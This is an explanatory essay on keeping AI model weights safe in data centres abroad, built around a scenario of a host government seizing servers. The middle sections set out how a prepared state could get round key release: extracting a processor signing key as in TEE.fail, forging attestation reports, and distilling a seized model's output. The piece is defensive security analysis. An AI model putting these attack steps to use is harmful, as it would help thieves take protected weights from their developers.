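Suppose an American cloud company runs an American developer's model on 10,000 chips abroad. The weights are encrypted on disk, and the developer's key server is in the United States. The host country then quarrels with the US government and sends soldiers into the data center.

If the staff have already cut the power, the soldiers get the chips and some encrypted files. They can't decrypt the files, because the machines lost the key when they shut down and a 256-bit key can't be guessed. The chips are worth about $350 million, at about $35,000 each, and have no kill switch, so the government can use them for whatever it likes. Within days, it could be using them to run an AI service with a published model, though not with the model the developer wanted to protect.

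If the machines are running without a trusted execution environment, an administrator can read the weights out of memory, and soldiers can order an administrator to do it. Copying a terabyte takes minutes, so the developer would probably lose the weights before anyone in America confirmed that soldiers were in the building.

With key release, the soldiers could query the model but not easily copy it, and they would need to keep the power on. They would also want to cut the outside connection so that the developer could not tell the software to stop, but this would also stop the session renewals. With 24-hour sessions, they could then use the model for at most 24 hours.

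That may be long enough to be valuable. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second, 10,000 chips would produce about 430 billion in a day. The government could train its own model to imitate this output, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 sample answers to train smaller versions of its R1 model. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, the seized data centre could generate that many in a quarter of an hour.

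The result would be an imitation, and probably a weaker one. A government that had been a paying customer could have quietly collected answers for months, so the seizure might not add much. The developer can limit the gain from a seizure by having the software answer only requests signed by known customers, or by shortening the sessions. One-hour sessions would give the soldiers an hour at most, but any network failure longer than that would stop the service for everyone. Such failures happen. In September 2025, Microsoft warned of slower traffic on its Azure cloud after cables in the Red Sea were damaged. Restarting is not very difficult, because the encrypted weights are already in the building and only the key has to arrive.

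A host country that can attack the hardware has better options, but mostly before it seizes the servers. Installing an interposer like the one in the TEE.fail attack normally requires switching the server off, which would erase the decryption key. Forging an attestation report after the seizure would not help much either, because the developer would refuse to send keys to any machine in a building it knew soldiers had taken.

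A patient government would therefore carry out the attack while relations were still good. It could hold a shipment of servers at customs for a week, or place its own people among the maintenance contractors. Its engineers could then extract the signing key from one Intel processor on the approved list, as TEE.fail demonstrated. With that key, the government could send the developer a forged report from another computer, together with a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip. If the key server accepted both, the government would receive the decryption key and could decrypt a copy of the weights outside any protection.

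The developer might never find out, though it could look for two requests using the same machine's identity, or also require a signature from the server's second security chip. Checking response times would not expose the forgery, because the computer sending it could be in the same city as the data centre.

A government that wants the weights also has to fool the key server only once, whereas someone unlocking stolen chips may have to defeat the locks on thousands of them. Key release therefore protects fairly well against a sudden seizure but much less well against a host that has prepared for years.

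### What companies and governments have promised

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to start complying. Even without the rule, the US government still has some power over access to models, as the June 2026 directive showed.

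Also in May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle were to operate it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous" security and reporting requirements. That month Microsoft said it was using its chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own.

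In May 2024 OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach an AI chip that has proved its identity, which is essentially key release. A year later, Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If such a limit were ten megabits a second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, which might give someone time to notice. The limit hinders a hacker using the company's network, but it wouldn't stop a soldier at the site from carrying the weights out on a drive.

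Anthropic also excluded some threats from its standard, including state programmes that specifically target the company. Intel and AMD had excluded physical attacks from their processors' security guarantees, so both exclusions apply if a host country tries to take the weights by physically attacking the machines.

The Gulf states have a good reason not to steal model weights. They need new chips every year or two and new models more often, and one discovered theft could end the supply of both. However, G42's chairman is also the Emirates' national security adviser. If the Emirates ever decided that a stolen model was worth more than the next delivery, they would not need to take the data centre by force, because G42 would have built it.
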